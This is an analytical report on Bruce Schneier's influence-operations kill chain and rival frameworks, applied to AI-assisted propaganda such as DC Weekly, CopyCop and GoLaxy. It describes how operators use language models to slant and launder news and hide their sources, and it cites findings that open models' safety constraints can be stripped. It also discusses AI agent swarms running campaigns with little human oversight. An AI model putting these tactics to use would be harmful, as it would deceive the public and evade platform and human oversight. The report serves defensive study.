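# Schneier's Information Operations Kill Chain and AI-Scaled Propaganda

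## The eight steps and Schneier's defence at each

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape what a population believes or does. Russia has run such operations against Ukraine, China against Taiwan and Iran against the United States. In 2019 Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, divided influence operations into eight steps and proposed a countermeasure to block each step or make it harder to carry out. He called the result a kill chain, a term computer security specialists had borrowed from the military.

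Definitions differ on how much secrecy matters. RAND's *Information Operations*, from which Schneier took his definition, covers gathering tactical information about an adversary and spreading propaganda to gain an advantage, but does not mention hiding. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who conceal who they are or what they intend. Schneier did not press the point, writing, "Basically, we know it when we see it." A commenter on the blog copy of his essay, *Influence Operations Kill Chain*, replied that if this were literally true, there would be little need for countermeasures. The objection is fair, because two of the eight steps are meant to keep people uncertain about what they are seeing.

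Schneier first used the term "information operation", which RAND treats as a synonym for "influence operation". He switched to the latter in August 2019 because the US Department of Defense had its own meaning for the former. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that older military doctrine counted electronic warfare and operations security as information operations, and these have little to do with fake accounts on Facebook.

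### The kill chain in computer security

American targeting doctrine sets out six steps for striking an enemy: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, used the idea to help defenders interrupt attacks in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The paper focuses on patient, well-funded intruders who attack the same network repeatedly.

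Such an intruder must complete seven phases in order. In reconnaissance, the intruder chooses and researches targets. Weaponization packages malicious code for delivery, often in a PDF or an Office document, and delivery sends it to the target, typically as an email attachment. Exploitation triggers the code. Installation leaves a back door, and command and control connects the infected machine to the intruder's server. The intruder can then take "actions on objectives", which usually means stealing data.

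Each phase depends on the one before, so a defender who blocks any of them stops the attack. As Hutchins and his co-authors put it, "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary." They also argued that intruders reuse tools and infrastructure because building everything afresh is expensive. Even if an intruder has a previously unseen exploit, a defender who has studied the last attempt can block this one if it uses the same email servers or back door. The intruder has to change every phase at once to get through.

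The fixed order also helps with diagnosis. A defender who catches an intruder at installation can assume that delivery and exploitation have succeeded, and can investigate how.

### From a rumour about AIDS to eight steps

Schneier took most of his steps from a Cold War case. On 17 July 1983, the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, a known front for KGB disinformation, printed a front-page letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"* reports that the letter blamed AIDS on Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and warned that similar work in Pakistan could bring the disease to India. The letter had little effect, and the next attempt came two years later, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023).

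In September 1985 the KGB cabled the Bulgarian security service that it was carrying out a series of measures to persuade foreigners that AIDS came from secret American weapons research. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, joined in. A study by the East German biologist Jakob Segal and his wife Lilli, which claimed to prove the story, circulated as a brochure at the 1986 summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare. According to *How the KGB Weaponized Fake News*, Dan Rather reported the rumour on the CBS evening news almost four years after the letter in *Patriot*.

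The Stasi registered this campaign as "Denver". Most writers, including Schneier, call it Operation Infektion, but that name is probably wrong. Wilson Center historians traced "Infektion" to a former Stasi officer whose office had no direct part in the campaign.

In *Operation Infektion*, a three-part video series for the New York Times, Ellick and Westbrook (2018) reduced the Soviet method to seven "commandments". Anthony Soules, a former National Security Agency (NSA) employee who led cybersecurity strategy at the drug company Amgen, then gave a presentation at a private event on treating such a list as a kill chain. Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, credited Soules with the concept, updated the commandments, attached a defence to each and added an eighth step, building audiences. EU vs Disinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation,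 notes that the KGB had relied on obscure newspapers. By 2019, propagandists could find a receptive audience on social media.

Schneier published that essay on the website Lawfare in April 2019 and asked for suggestions. In August he published a revision, *8 Ways to Stay Ahead of Influence Operations*, in the magazine Foreign Policy, with the steps in a new order.

| August 2019 | April 2019 | New York Times commandment, 2018 |
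|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the cracks | 1 | 1. Find the cracks |
| 2. Build audiences | 4 | none |
| 3. Seed distortion | 2 | 2. Create a big lie |
| 4. Wrap it in kernels of truth | 3 | 3. Wrap the lie in a kernel of truth |
| 5. Conceal your hand | 5 | 4. Conceal your hand |
| 6. Cultivate proxies | 6 ("useful idiots") | 5. Find a useful idiot |
| 7. Deny involvement | 7 | 6. Deny everything |
| 8. Play the long game | 8 | 7. Play the long game |

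### The steps in order

An operator begins by finding the cracks (step 1), the social, demographic, economic and ethnic divisions in a society. Almost any crack will do if the aim is only to wear down trust in government, but an operator who wants a particular policy outcome needs one that bears on that policy. In 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that China-linked operators had exploited existing American worries about energy prices and the local effects of data centres, though it found no sign that the material had spread much beyond their own accounts.

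Schneier's defence at step 1 is to strengthen what he calls common political knowledge, an idea Farrell and Schneier (2018) developed in *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*. People in a stable democracy contest who is in charge, but they share knowledge of who the political actors are and how those actors can form coalitions and win support. An attacker can flood public debate until that shared knowledge breaks down. Much of the remedy depends on politicians, who would have to impose consequences on their own side for using the same techniques. In *Information Attacks against Democracies*, Schneier and Farrell (2018) say that such attacks by insiders are just as threatening as attacks by foreigners. Schneier also wants ordinary citizens to become reflexively suspicious of anything that makes them angry at their fellow citizens.

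Step 2 is building audiences. The operator can own an outlet, as the Russian state owns the television channel RT, or cultivate people who are likely to be receptive. In 2016 Russian operators created social media accounts, some run by people and some by bots, made them look legitimate and gathered followers. Schneier writes that two subtler tactics emerged as platforms got better at deleting such accounts. In microtargeting, an account joins an existing social circle and engages with only a few of its members. The other tactic is to court a handful of journalists or influencers who already have an audience.

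At this step, social media companies should recognise the behaviour of troll farms and delete their accounts early, before they gain standing. The companies should also share what they know with each other, because one operation often runs on several platforms. The NSA and US Cyber Command worked with the FBI and the companies on takedowns of this kind during the 2018 midterm elections. Schneier doubted that the companies' goodwill would last, because their profits "depend on engagement and not accuracy", and thought that legislation might be necessary.

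Seeding distortion (step 3) has changed most since the 1980s. The KGB told one big lie, whereas a modern operator puts out many contradictory stories, a "firehose of falsehood" that may include slanted news, extremist blog posts and deepfake videos. Schneier asks platforms to identify and label the fakes, and schools to teach digital literacy, as Finland's do. He does not expect digital literacy to achieve much on its own, because people often share a false story to show which side they are on, and then care less about whether it is true.

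A false story spreads better with some fact in it, so in step 4 the operator builds it around a kernel of truth. Schneier's examples are the stolen emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and the documents stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in France. Mixing a few forgeries in with genuine emails works even better. The KGB's rumour also contained facts, since the disease was real and Fort Detrick did house an army institute for research on infectious diseases. The defence falls mainly to journalists, who should ask where a leak came from before they publish it. Schneier says that merely debunking a story can amplify it, so they should also report the larger true story behind the kernel.

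At step 5, the operator hides who is behind the campaign. The anonymous scientist in *Patriot* was one such disguise, and OpenAI reported a more elaborate one in August 2026. ChatGPT users, very likely from Russia, were promoting an "expert community" called the International Burke Institute, whose website gave a street address in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian, but an article on the site called Germany's traffic-light coalition "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

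Schneier's defence at this step is "attribution, attribution, attribution", which means quickly establishing, with evidence, who runs the operation. Platforms and intelligence agencies have to do this together. He also wants platforms to be more open about their algorithms and to show more clearly where an article was first published, and he wants regulation where they have no business reason to comply.

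Readers of the blog copy of the April essay, *Towards an Information Operations Kill Chain*, criticised this part most strongly. One argued that strict attribution destroys anonymous speech, which democracies need. Schneier asks only for the exposure of particular operations, though the objection would be serious against a proposal to identify every speaker. Another reader, Clive Robinson, pointed out that an attacker can easily plant clues that incriminate someone else, and said a government should accuse nobody in public without evidence that would stand up in court. This objection is harder to answer, and even a careful investigation can leave gaps. For example, OpenAI could not determine how the Russian operators it investigated were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may also have represented the institute.

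Proxies (step 6) are real people or outlets who believe the operator's message and spread it, often without knowing where it came from. The operator encourages them to take more extreme positions and to act offline, such as by holding political rallies. It can be hard to tell how much a proxy knows. Segal always said he began his AIDS research on his own initiative, but a Stasi officer told the Bulgarians that the service had somehow drawn him to it. The Wilson Center historians leave the question open because 90 per cent of the Stasi foreign-intelligence files disappeared in 1989 and 1990.

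Proxies are mostly citizens exercising their right to speak, and Schneier does not want governments to regulate them. Platforms already decide whose posts to amplify and can give less reach to people who spread harmful material. Other influencers can reply with the truth. He concedes that no amount of this will persuade true believers, and would aim it only at people whose minds are still open.

When someone exposes the operation, the operator denies involvement (step 7), even if the truth is obvious. Russia did this over the 2016 election. In the 2018 midterms, Schneier writes, it instead let rumours of its involvement spread, since an operator who wants people to trust nothing benefits from their suspicion. The defence is for governments to publish convincing evidence, including evidence they would prefer to keep classified. Schneier rejects the recommendation Rob Joyce of the NSA made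 in a 2016 talk, that people trust the government without such evidence. Disclosure is a good reply to a flat denial but does less against the 2018 tactic, because proof of a small operation could help spread the belief that Russians are everywhere. Schneier offers no specific defence for that case.

Finally, the operator plays the long game (step 8), running many operations in the expectation that most will fail. The AIDS rumour failed in 1983 but had succeeded by 1987. Although Russian intelligence admitted the KGB's role in 1992, the French edition of the Russian outlet Sputnik was still citing Segal's thesis in February 2018. Schneier's defences are counterattacks on operators' ability to work, like those Cyber Command carried out in 2018, along with sanctions and criminal indictments. An indicted Russian will almost certainly never stand trial in America, but the prospect of never being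 able to travel abroad may deter some people from the work. He also urges politicians and platforms to think beyond the next election or earnings report, which is sound advice, but he offers no mechanism for getting them to do so.

### What changed between April and August

Moving audience building from fourth place to second brought the order closer to practice, because accounts need time to look established before anyone believes what they post. It also fits Schneier's advice for the step. In April he told platforms only to detect and delete propagandists' accounts, and in August he added that they should do so early and across companies. The August version was also the first to mention microtargeting and courting influencers. Both tactics are adaptations to takedowns, which had therefore already begun to change how propagandists behaved. For example, a platform has much less to notice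 in an account that talks to six people than in one with sixty thousand followers.

This is why the term changed from "useful idiots" to "proxies". A journalist an operator picked out and cultivated for months isn't necessarily foolish, and the older phrase made such people easy to overlook.

Schneier also became more pessimistic about step 1. In April he wrote that the cracks could be made harder to exploit but not entirely fixed, because they come from the diversity that makes democracies strong. In August he kept that passage and added that this was "essentially an unfixable problem", so more depends on the later steps. He added most of the new material to those steps: labels for deepfakes at step 3, a warning to the media at step 4, and sanctions and indictments at step 8.

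### Where the analogy gives out

Schneier never claimed an exact parallel with computer intrusion. The original kill chain describes an attacker who moves through a sequence of steps against a single network or organisation. In an influence operation, an operator can take several steps at once, take them out of order or skip some, and what looks like one operation may be several, run by different actors with different targets. In this respect his list is more like ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' tactics maintained by MITRE. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes those tactics as unordered and notes that not all of them need occur in a single intrusion.

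Defenders therefore lose two things they get from the original: a way to diagnose an operation and the promise that one good block is enough. Someone who finds a proxy repeating a false story cannot infer that the operator built an audience beforehand, because the operator may have borrowed the proxy's. Schneier wrote in April that none of the countermeasures is sufficient on its own, and that disrupting an operation will take more than disrupting one step at one time. However, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), who have since adapted the kill chain, argue in *Interrupting the Chain* that a defender needs to interrupt only one stage, though they grant that stages overlap and run in parallel.

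Defending several steps together requires coordination. A company defending its own network can put a control at every phase and check whether the controls work, but Schneier's countermeasures are spread across institutions that do not answer to one another. A platform can delete an account but cannot declassify the intelligence that shows who ran it, and neither the platform nor the intelligence agency controls what a newspaper does with a stolen email. Schneier calls for a coordinated effort between government, internet platforms, the media and others, but does not say who should lead it.

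## Choosing a kill chain for an operation that uses AI

Most later writers cite Schneier's essay as a forerunner and then build their own chain for a narrower purpose. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, group his model with the broader ones that deal with an operator's overall strategy. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, mention it in a footnote and explain that they wanted something simpler for studying language models. Loth and colleagues built a five-stage chain around tests of human readers because earlier chains mainly described operators. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, use ten phases to run simulated campaigns.

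No published analysis appears to trace an AI-assisted operation through all eight steps. The closest is a 2024 security conference talk by Franky Saegerman, a former NATO analyst. Blackbird.AI, a monitoring company, wrote it up in *Black Hat 2024* (2024). The write-up lists seven tactics, from exploiting cracks to playing the long game. It also describes several campaigns and the spread of fake local news sites, many of them AI-generated, but it does not match the tactics to the cases. The list leaves out audience building, so it is the New York Times list of 2018. The seven-step chain in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (February 2026), concerns attacks on AI systems, not propaganda.

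An analyst therefore has to choose among many models. The survey *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) includes DISARM, a catalogue of phases, tactics and techniques that follows the design of MITRE's ATT&CK. It also includes *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media*, in which Bergh adapted the intrusion kill chain to study how an operation changes how its audience acts. Three other chains are more useful for operations that use AI. Two deal with AI directly, and Meta researchers designed the third for investigating real accounts and websites.

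### RICHDATA: how operators produce a campaign

In 2021, Katerina Sedova and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described how human operators run a disinformation campaign, which they likened to digital marketing. Their framework, RICHDATA, has seven stages. Operators first study the people they want to manipulate (reconnaissance), then build the accounts, groups and believable personas that will carry the message (infrastructure). They produce material ranging from memes to long articles (content), put it online (deployment) and spread it with the help of bots and platform algorithms (amplification). They then engage directly with real users to keep them involved (trolling). The last stage is actualization, when those users change their minds or take action.

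RICHDATA has no stage for concealing or denying responsibility, which are two of Schneier's eight steps. But it has separate stages for making, posting and spreading a story, most of which Schneier puts under seeding distortion. Separate stages are useful for describing an operation that uses AI, because a machine can take over the writing while people still do everything else.

In the second part of the study, CSET examined what machine learning would add. It could sift personal data during reconnaissance to pick out individuals, and text generators and deepfake tools could already produce content at scale. CSET thought that bots working with human operators might soon imitate ordinary users well enough to troll people with tailored messages. It also expected firms that sell influence as a service to adopt these tools.

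The recommendations are addressed to institutions, so an analyst has to work out which stage each one would affect. Keeping user data away from operators would hamper reconnaissance. Newsrooms could limit amplification by agreeing on how to report a false story without spreading it. Labeling chatbots, another recommendation, might help against trolling, though an operator running its own bot has no reason to label it.

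### Four places to intervene against a language model

Goldstein and colleagues, Sedova among them, held a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021 and published their study in January 2023. They asked what a propagandist needs in order to use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write, translate and converse. Someone must have built a model that writes realistic text, and the propagandist needs reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that the text can sway. Defenders can therefore intervene at model design, model access, content dissemination or belief formation.

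At the model design stage, developers could make their models' output easier to detect or train the models to stick to facts, and governments could restrict the hardware. The authors doubt that such measures are politically feasible, because almost every developer would have to agree to them. A model that sticks to facts would also do little against an operation that publishes accurate but slanted articles.

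Propagandists can use someone else's model, build one or steal one. AI providers can tighten their usage rules and guard against theft, but they cannot recall a model that is already public. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from the NATO-accredited Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, reports exploitable weaknesses in all eight LLMs tested and an 80 per cent success rate in removing the safety constraints from open-source models. Controlling access therefore works best against operators who rely on a company's hosted model.

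At the content dissemination stage, platforms could require proof that an account belongs to a person, or adopt standards for provenance, which is verifiable information about where a text, image or video came from. They also need help from AI developers, because a platform will struggle to tell whether a campaign used an LLM unless developers can trace the text to a model. At belief formation, the options are media literacy campaigns and AI tools that help readers judge what they see. Goldstein and colleagues warn that literacy campaigns may also make people trust legitimate news less.

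"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations: Emerging Threats and Potential Mitigations" judges each measure by its technical feasibility, social feasibility, possible side effects and impact. For example, warning people about AI-written text is easy, but it would achieve much less than removing all such text from the internet, which nobody can do. This comparison is more careful than any in Schneier's essays, but it covers fewer defences. It leaves out measures that work on a propagandist's intentions, such as threats of retaliation, and so excludes Schneier's sanctions and indictments. The paper also notes that influence operations can succeed without any AI.

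### How the forecasts turned out

Goldstein and colleagues predicted that LLMs would bring in more propagandists, favour hired firms and make campaigns larger and cheaper. They also expected more persuasive messages, text that was harder for investigators to spot, and new tactics such as one-on-one chatbots. In *Cheap Tricks*, written for the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) checked these expectations against well-documented campaigns.

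The predictions about scale came true. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that uses LLMs to plagiarise, translate and edit news articles, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. The prediction about hired firms also has some support. Accounts linked to Sneer Review, an operation that probably began in China, posted both for and against China, which suggests that a contractor ran them for several clients.

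Quality did not keep up. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and little engagement from real users. The text was not especially hard to spot either. CopyCop's sites ran nearly identical headlines, and some articles still contained the prompts its operators had given the AI. Goldstein and colleagues had reasoned that LLMs could make operations harder to detect, because investigators often catch them by their copied-and-pasted text and an LLM could word every message differently.

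These results need some caution because researchers can only examine the operations they have found, and a campaign that hid its use of AI well would not be in the sample. Low engagement also doesn't prove that an operation reached few people. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, concluded that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility.

It is still unclear whether the forecast about bots that hold convincing conversations has come true. Leaked documents show that the Chinese company GoLaxy claims to profile users and write tailored messages for large operations, but by November 2025 Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign. In April 2026 NATO StratCom COE reported that groups of AI agents can run a full disinformation campaign with minimal human oversight. This finding about capability is weaker evidence for the forecast than an observed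 campaign would be.

### Ten phases that investigators can observe

CopyCop's leftover prompts are the kind of evidence that Nimmo and Hutchins wanted investigators to record in a common format. Hutchins had co-written the original intrusion kill chain. They thought the existing models used conflicting terms, so that "exploitation" could mean running malicious code or amplifying a story with bots. They also thought each model covered only one kind of threat, whereas an operation such as Ghostwriter combined hacking with disinformation. Their own chain covers scams and espionage as well as propaganda.

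| Phase | What the operator does | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Obtains accounts, web domains, servers or offices | The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, rented offices in Saint Petersburg |
| 2. Disguising assets | Makes them look authentic | Many operations gave fake accounts AI-generated faces |
| 3. Gathering information | Researches targets and topics | The Internet Research Agency tracked the size and activity of American social media groups |
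| 4. Coordinating and planning | Organises people or automated accounts | An anti-vaccine network trained people in harassment on Telegram |
| 5. Testing platform defences | Sends trial material to see what defenders catch | Russian military intelligence sent test phishing emails in 2016 |
| 6. Evading detection | Keeps sidestepping filters | The anti-vaccine network spelled the French word "vaccin" as "vaxcin" |
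| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Posts without trying to reach a particular audience | The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service |
| 8. Targeted engagement | Puts material in front of chosen people | An Iranian operation used Scottish independence hashtags |
| 9. Compromising assets | Tries to take over other people's accounts or information | Russian military intelligence stole Clinton campaign emails |
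| 10. Enabling longevity | Tries to survive a takedown or exposure | The Chinese operation Spamouflage revived a deleted persona and announced its new account |

Most kill chains begin with reconnaissance, but Nimmo and Hutchins start theirs earlier because an operator who researches people on social media has probably already acquired an internet address, an email address and an account. A defender who detects these acquisitions may be able to stop the operation before it posts anything.

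Nimmo and Hutchins's chain includes only behaviour that investigators can observe directly or demonstrate with high confidence. It therefore excludes an operator's strategic goal and the overall health of a society, which is the subject of Schneier's first step. The phases are modular, meaning that an operation can skip some. Nimmo and Hutchins say in one place that disrupting a single tactic can disrupt an entire operation, and in another that it can disrupt "at least part" of one. The weaker claim fits a modular chain better, since an operation can hardly depend on a phase it can skip.

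In a hypothetical example, an investigator uses the chain to examine fake accounts that share an unusual email provider, have AI-generated profile pictures, and post links to state media. Looking for the combination of provider and picture could catch more accounts before they post. The investigator then checks the records of other operations. If scammers and spies use the same kind of picture but not the same email provider, a detector for the pictures is worth building first. The investigator's team then shares its record with other companies and independent researchers, who may have seen different parts of the operation.

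### One fake news site, four analyses

Suppose an operator sets up a website that poses as the local newspaper of a town whose hospital is about to close. An LLM rewrites real articles to slant them against the regional government and adds a few invented ones. Fake accounts post links to the articles in local Facebook groups, and eventually a radio presenter reads one of the invented stories on air.

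An analyst using Schneier's steps would start with the hospital's closure, which is the crack. The rewritten articles supply the kernels of truth, and the presenter is a proxy. The analyst would also consider what people with no control over the website could do. For example, the radio station could check where its stories come from, and a government that knew who ran the site could publish the evidence. However, the analysis would be much the same if people had written the articles, so it gives no clues about the AI.

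An analyst using RICHDATA would see where the operator had saved labour. The LLM did most of the content creation, but someone still had to create the accounts and find the Facebook groups. The actualization stage would also lead the analyst to check whether anyone in the town had changed their mind or acted on the story, which none of Schneier's steps covers. But an analyst who kept to RICHDATA's seven stages could describe the whole operation without considering who was behind it.

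An analyst using Goldstein and colleagues' four points would first establish which model wrote the articles. If it was a company's hosted model, the provider can close the operator's account and tell Facebook what it knows. If the operator ran an open model on its own computers, the provider has no account to close, and defenders have to work on distribution and the audience. The analyst would mention the hospital only as a reason the audience was susceptible, and would barely mention the presenter.

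An analyst using Nimmo and Hutchins's phases would list the evidence: the domain registration, the fake reporters' portraits, the accounts and the times they posted. Posting links in local groups counts as targeted engagement. So does emailing the story to the presenter, if the operator did that, but investigators would need the presenter to show them the email. AI use goes on the list only if it left a trace. The list could be accurate and still not explain why the town was receptive.

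The PeaceData case suggests how AI changes that list. PeaceData was a fake news site that the Internet Research Agency ran in 2020, with invented editors whose faces were AI-generated. It recruited unwitting freelance writers through job forums and LinkedIn and paid them through PayPal, and some later told their stories to reporters. An operator with an LLM doesn't need freelancers, so investigators would no longer have the witnesses, job advertisements and payments to examine. Leftover prompts and the AI provider's records may replace some of that evidence, but outsiders can't see the provider's records unless it shares them.

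For a live investigation, Nimmo and Hutchins's phases are the best place to start because another team can check every entry. If investigators find signs of a hosted LLM, they have reason to turn to Goldstein and colleagues' four points and contact the provider. Schneier's steps are more useful for deciding what a newspaper or a government should do about the findings.

| Model | Who would use it | Question |
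|---|---|---|
| Schneier's eight steps | Governments, editors and others planning a joint response | Which divisions does the operation exploit, and which institutions can respond? |
| RICHDATA | Researchers and platform staff studying how campaigns work | Which parts of the work can AI take over? |
| Goldstein and colleagues' four points | AI developers and the officials who regulate them | Where could a defender stop a propagandist from using an LLM effectively? |
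| Nimmo and Hutchins's ten phases | Investigators at platforms, AI companies and research groups | What has the operator observably done, and how early could someone have caught it? |

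## Taking an AI-assisted operation through the eight steps

DC Weekly was a real site that resembled the invented newspaper in the hospital example. It posed as an American news outlet, with a professional template, fictional journalists and constant new articles. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operators used it to plant more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, among thousands of ordinary articles from other outlets. One of the invented stories was that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of the US Congress.

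*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the operators' output before and after they switched to AI. The study does not use Schneier's steps, so the mapping below is this report's own interpretation of its evidence.

### Before and after the switch

Until September 2023 the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and replaced the source's name with DC Weekly's. Around 20 September they stopped copying the wording. Searches for phrases from the new articles found no matches, but the articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as same-day stories from other outlets, chiefly Fox News and Russian state media. One article still carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

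Wack and colleagues had downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure, and they analysed the 22,889 articles it published from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in their baseline period, which ended before the operators cut back sharply in the two months leading up to the switch. A regression discontinuity analysis also found a significant jump in weekly output at the date of the switch, but this result is less convincing because the slump just before that date would make any jump look bigger. The slump may also mean that the operators were reorganising, perhaps with more staff or money, and Wack and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other internal changes.

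The change of sources is another confound, but only in part, because AI widened the choice of articles the operators could use. An operator who copies word for word needs articles that already have the right slant, and few outlets publish them. Once a model could add the slant, the operators could take almost any story from Fox News. Some of the extra output probably came from this larger supply.

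To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics. If *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i* in an article, the article's entropy is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. An article wholly about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as the article spreads across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 per cent, though the paper calls it almost a doubling. Because each article is scored separately, a site that ran one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would still average zero. The increase therefore shows that the typical article mixed more topics, not that the site covered more of them.

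A different test gives better evidence that the coverage changed. The researchers used a language model to score how strongly articles from June and October concerned particular subjects. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which probably accounts for some of the shift towards foreign news, but guns and crime rose even after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended the change.

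The survey used ten randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. The 880 participants, all American adults, read an article and rated how much they agreed with its main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers of older and newer articles also found the site about equally credible, with a gap of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

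The AI articles were about as persuasive as the ones the operators had been stealing from RT and The Gateway Pundit, but nobody knows how they compare with what the operators would have written themselves. The survey also gave every participant an article to read, whereas a propagandist has to get people to the article first.

### DC Weekly, step by step

**Find the cracks (step 1).** Leftover notes in a few articles reveal some of the operators' instructions. According to one note, the article favours Republicans and Trump and shows Democrats and Biden in a negative light. The operators themselves had apparently chosen to exploit the party divide. The model had the narrower job of scoring other outlets' articles for importance. It gave a score of 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the tax agency, partly because the story could affect public trust in government. Wack and colleagues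 presume that the operators published the articles with the highest scores, but the notes do not confirm this.

**Build audiences (step 2).** The site had existed in its current form since June 2021, more than two years before the switch. AI helped keep it stocked with news, so a visitor arriving from a search engine would find what looked like a working newsroom. The study has no readership figures, so we don't know whether the extra articles attracted more readers.

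**Seed distortion (step 3).** The leaked notes show a model slanting real news, but not writing the yacht story or any of the other inventions. This limits what a defender can learn from the 2.4 figure, because the inventions were the purpose of the site. AI made the rest cheaper to produce, but the rest was probably there mainly as a backdrop.

**Wrap it in kernels of truth (step 4).** AI's contribution is clearest here. The model rewrote a real article in a different tone while keeping its facts and quotations, and it translated Russian state media into English. Previously, the operators had to find slanted articles about real events that someone else had written.

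**Conceal your hand (step 5).** Anyone who pasted a sentence from an old DC Weekly article into a search engine could find the original. Rewriting the articles with AI removed that clue but left a worse one, because the operator's instructions appeared in published text. It is unclear whether the operators wanted to hide their sources or only to slant the articles.

**The last three steps.** The study does not connect AI with the people who repeated the yacht story, who were the operation's most valuable proxies (step 6), and it reports nothing about denials (step 7). In the long game (step 8), several similar sites named after other American cities appeared within months of the BBC's report. Research on CopyCop cited by Wack and colleagues found that these sites also used AI. AI may have made the rebuilding faster, but the operators could also have filled a new site quickly by going back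 to copying.

### Is distribution still the hard part?

DC Weekly fits a view set out in *Political Disinformation and AI* (Schneier, 2023) around the time of the switch. Language models make propaganda cheap enough for more countries, and for domestic groups, to produce. But "the hard part is distribution", because a propagandist needs fake accounts to post the material and others to push it into the mainstream, and platforms had become better at finding both kinds of account. Meta had just removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to one Chinese campaign. Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, made the same point in 2024, according to the public broadcaster KQED. He said that AI increases volume and improves translation but does not solve the problem of distribution.

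Schneier warned about accounts that behave normally nearly all the time, posting about an invented daily life and joining interest groups, and only occasionally say something political. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calls them persona bots. One of them has negligible influence, but an operator could run thousands or millions. Before AI, an operator had to pay someone to write the everyday posts.

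In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied language, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could map a social network, approach each community in its own style of language, test many versions of a message and stay active around the clock. In their view, this would remove the limits of cost, pace and experimentation that held back human-run operations.

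Their example of those limits is the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign of 2016. Only 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. These figures are weak support for the argument, because they don't show that a shortage of labour was the reason so few people saw most of the material. If the campaign mainly reached people who already followed accounts of that kind, a much larger one might have reached the same people more often. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a measure of opinions or turnout could miss.

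The two views differ less than they seem to, since a large set of persona bots with a common goal would nearly be a swarm. They differ on whether AI-run accounts can win an audience of real people before platforms remove them.

### Reaching people in recent operations

So far, fake accounts have mostly failed to do this. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that output grew while quality stayed low in several networks of this kind. One was Falsos Amigos, which used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to republish Chinese state television as AI-written summaries and translations. Some of its pictures still had the broadcaster's logo.

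Shadow Play is a harder case. This network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels used AI voiceovers and drew 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy count it as a failure to engage real people, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. They may be right, but many people watch videos without commenting.

The leaked GoLaxy documents are the best evidence that someone is trying to build what Schroeder and colleagues describe. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) summarises independent reviews of the documents. The company's "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, and the reviews link it to campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. The Hong Kong campaign predates ChatGPT by two years, so it is poor evidence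 about current models. Given Graphika's doubts, the documents are better evidence that GoLaxy wants to build a swarm than that it has a working one.

The most useful comparison is an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, because its operators used the same AI tool to reach people in two different ways. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes both. The operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors, and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. The articles scored 4 and the comments 2 on OpenAI's 1-to-6 scale of reach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and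 Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

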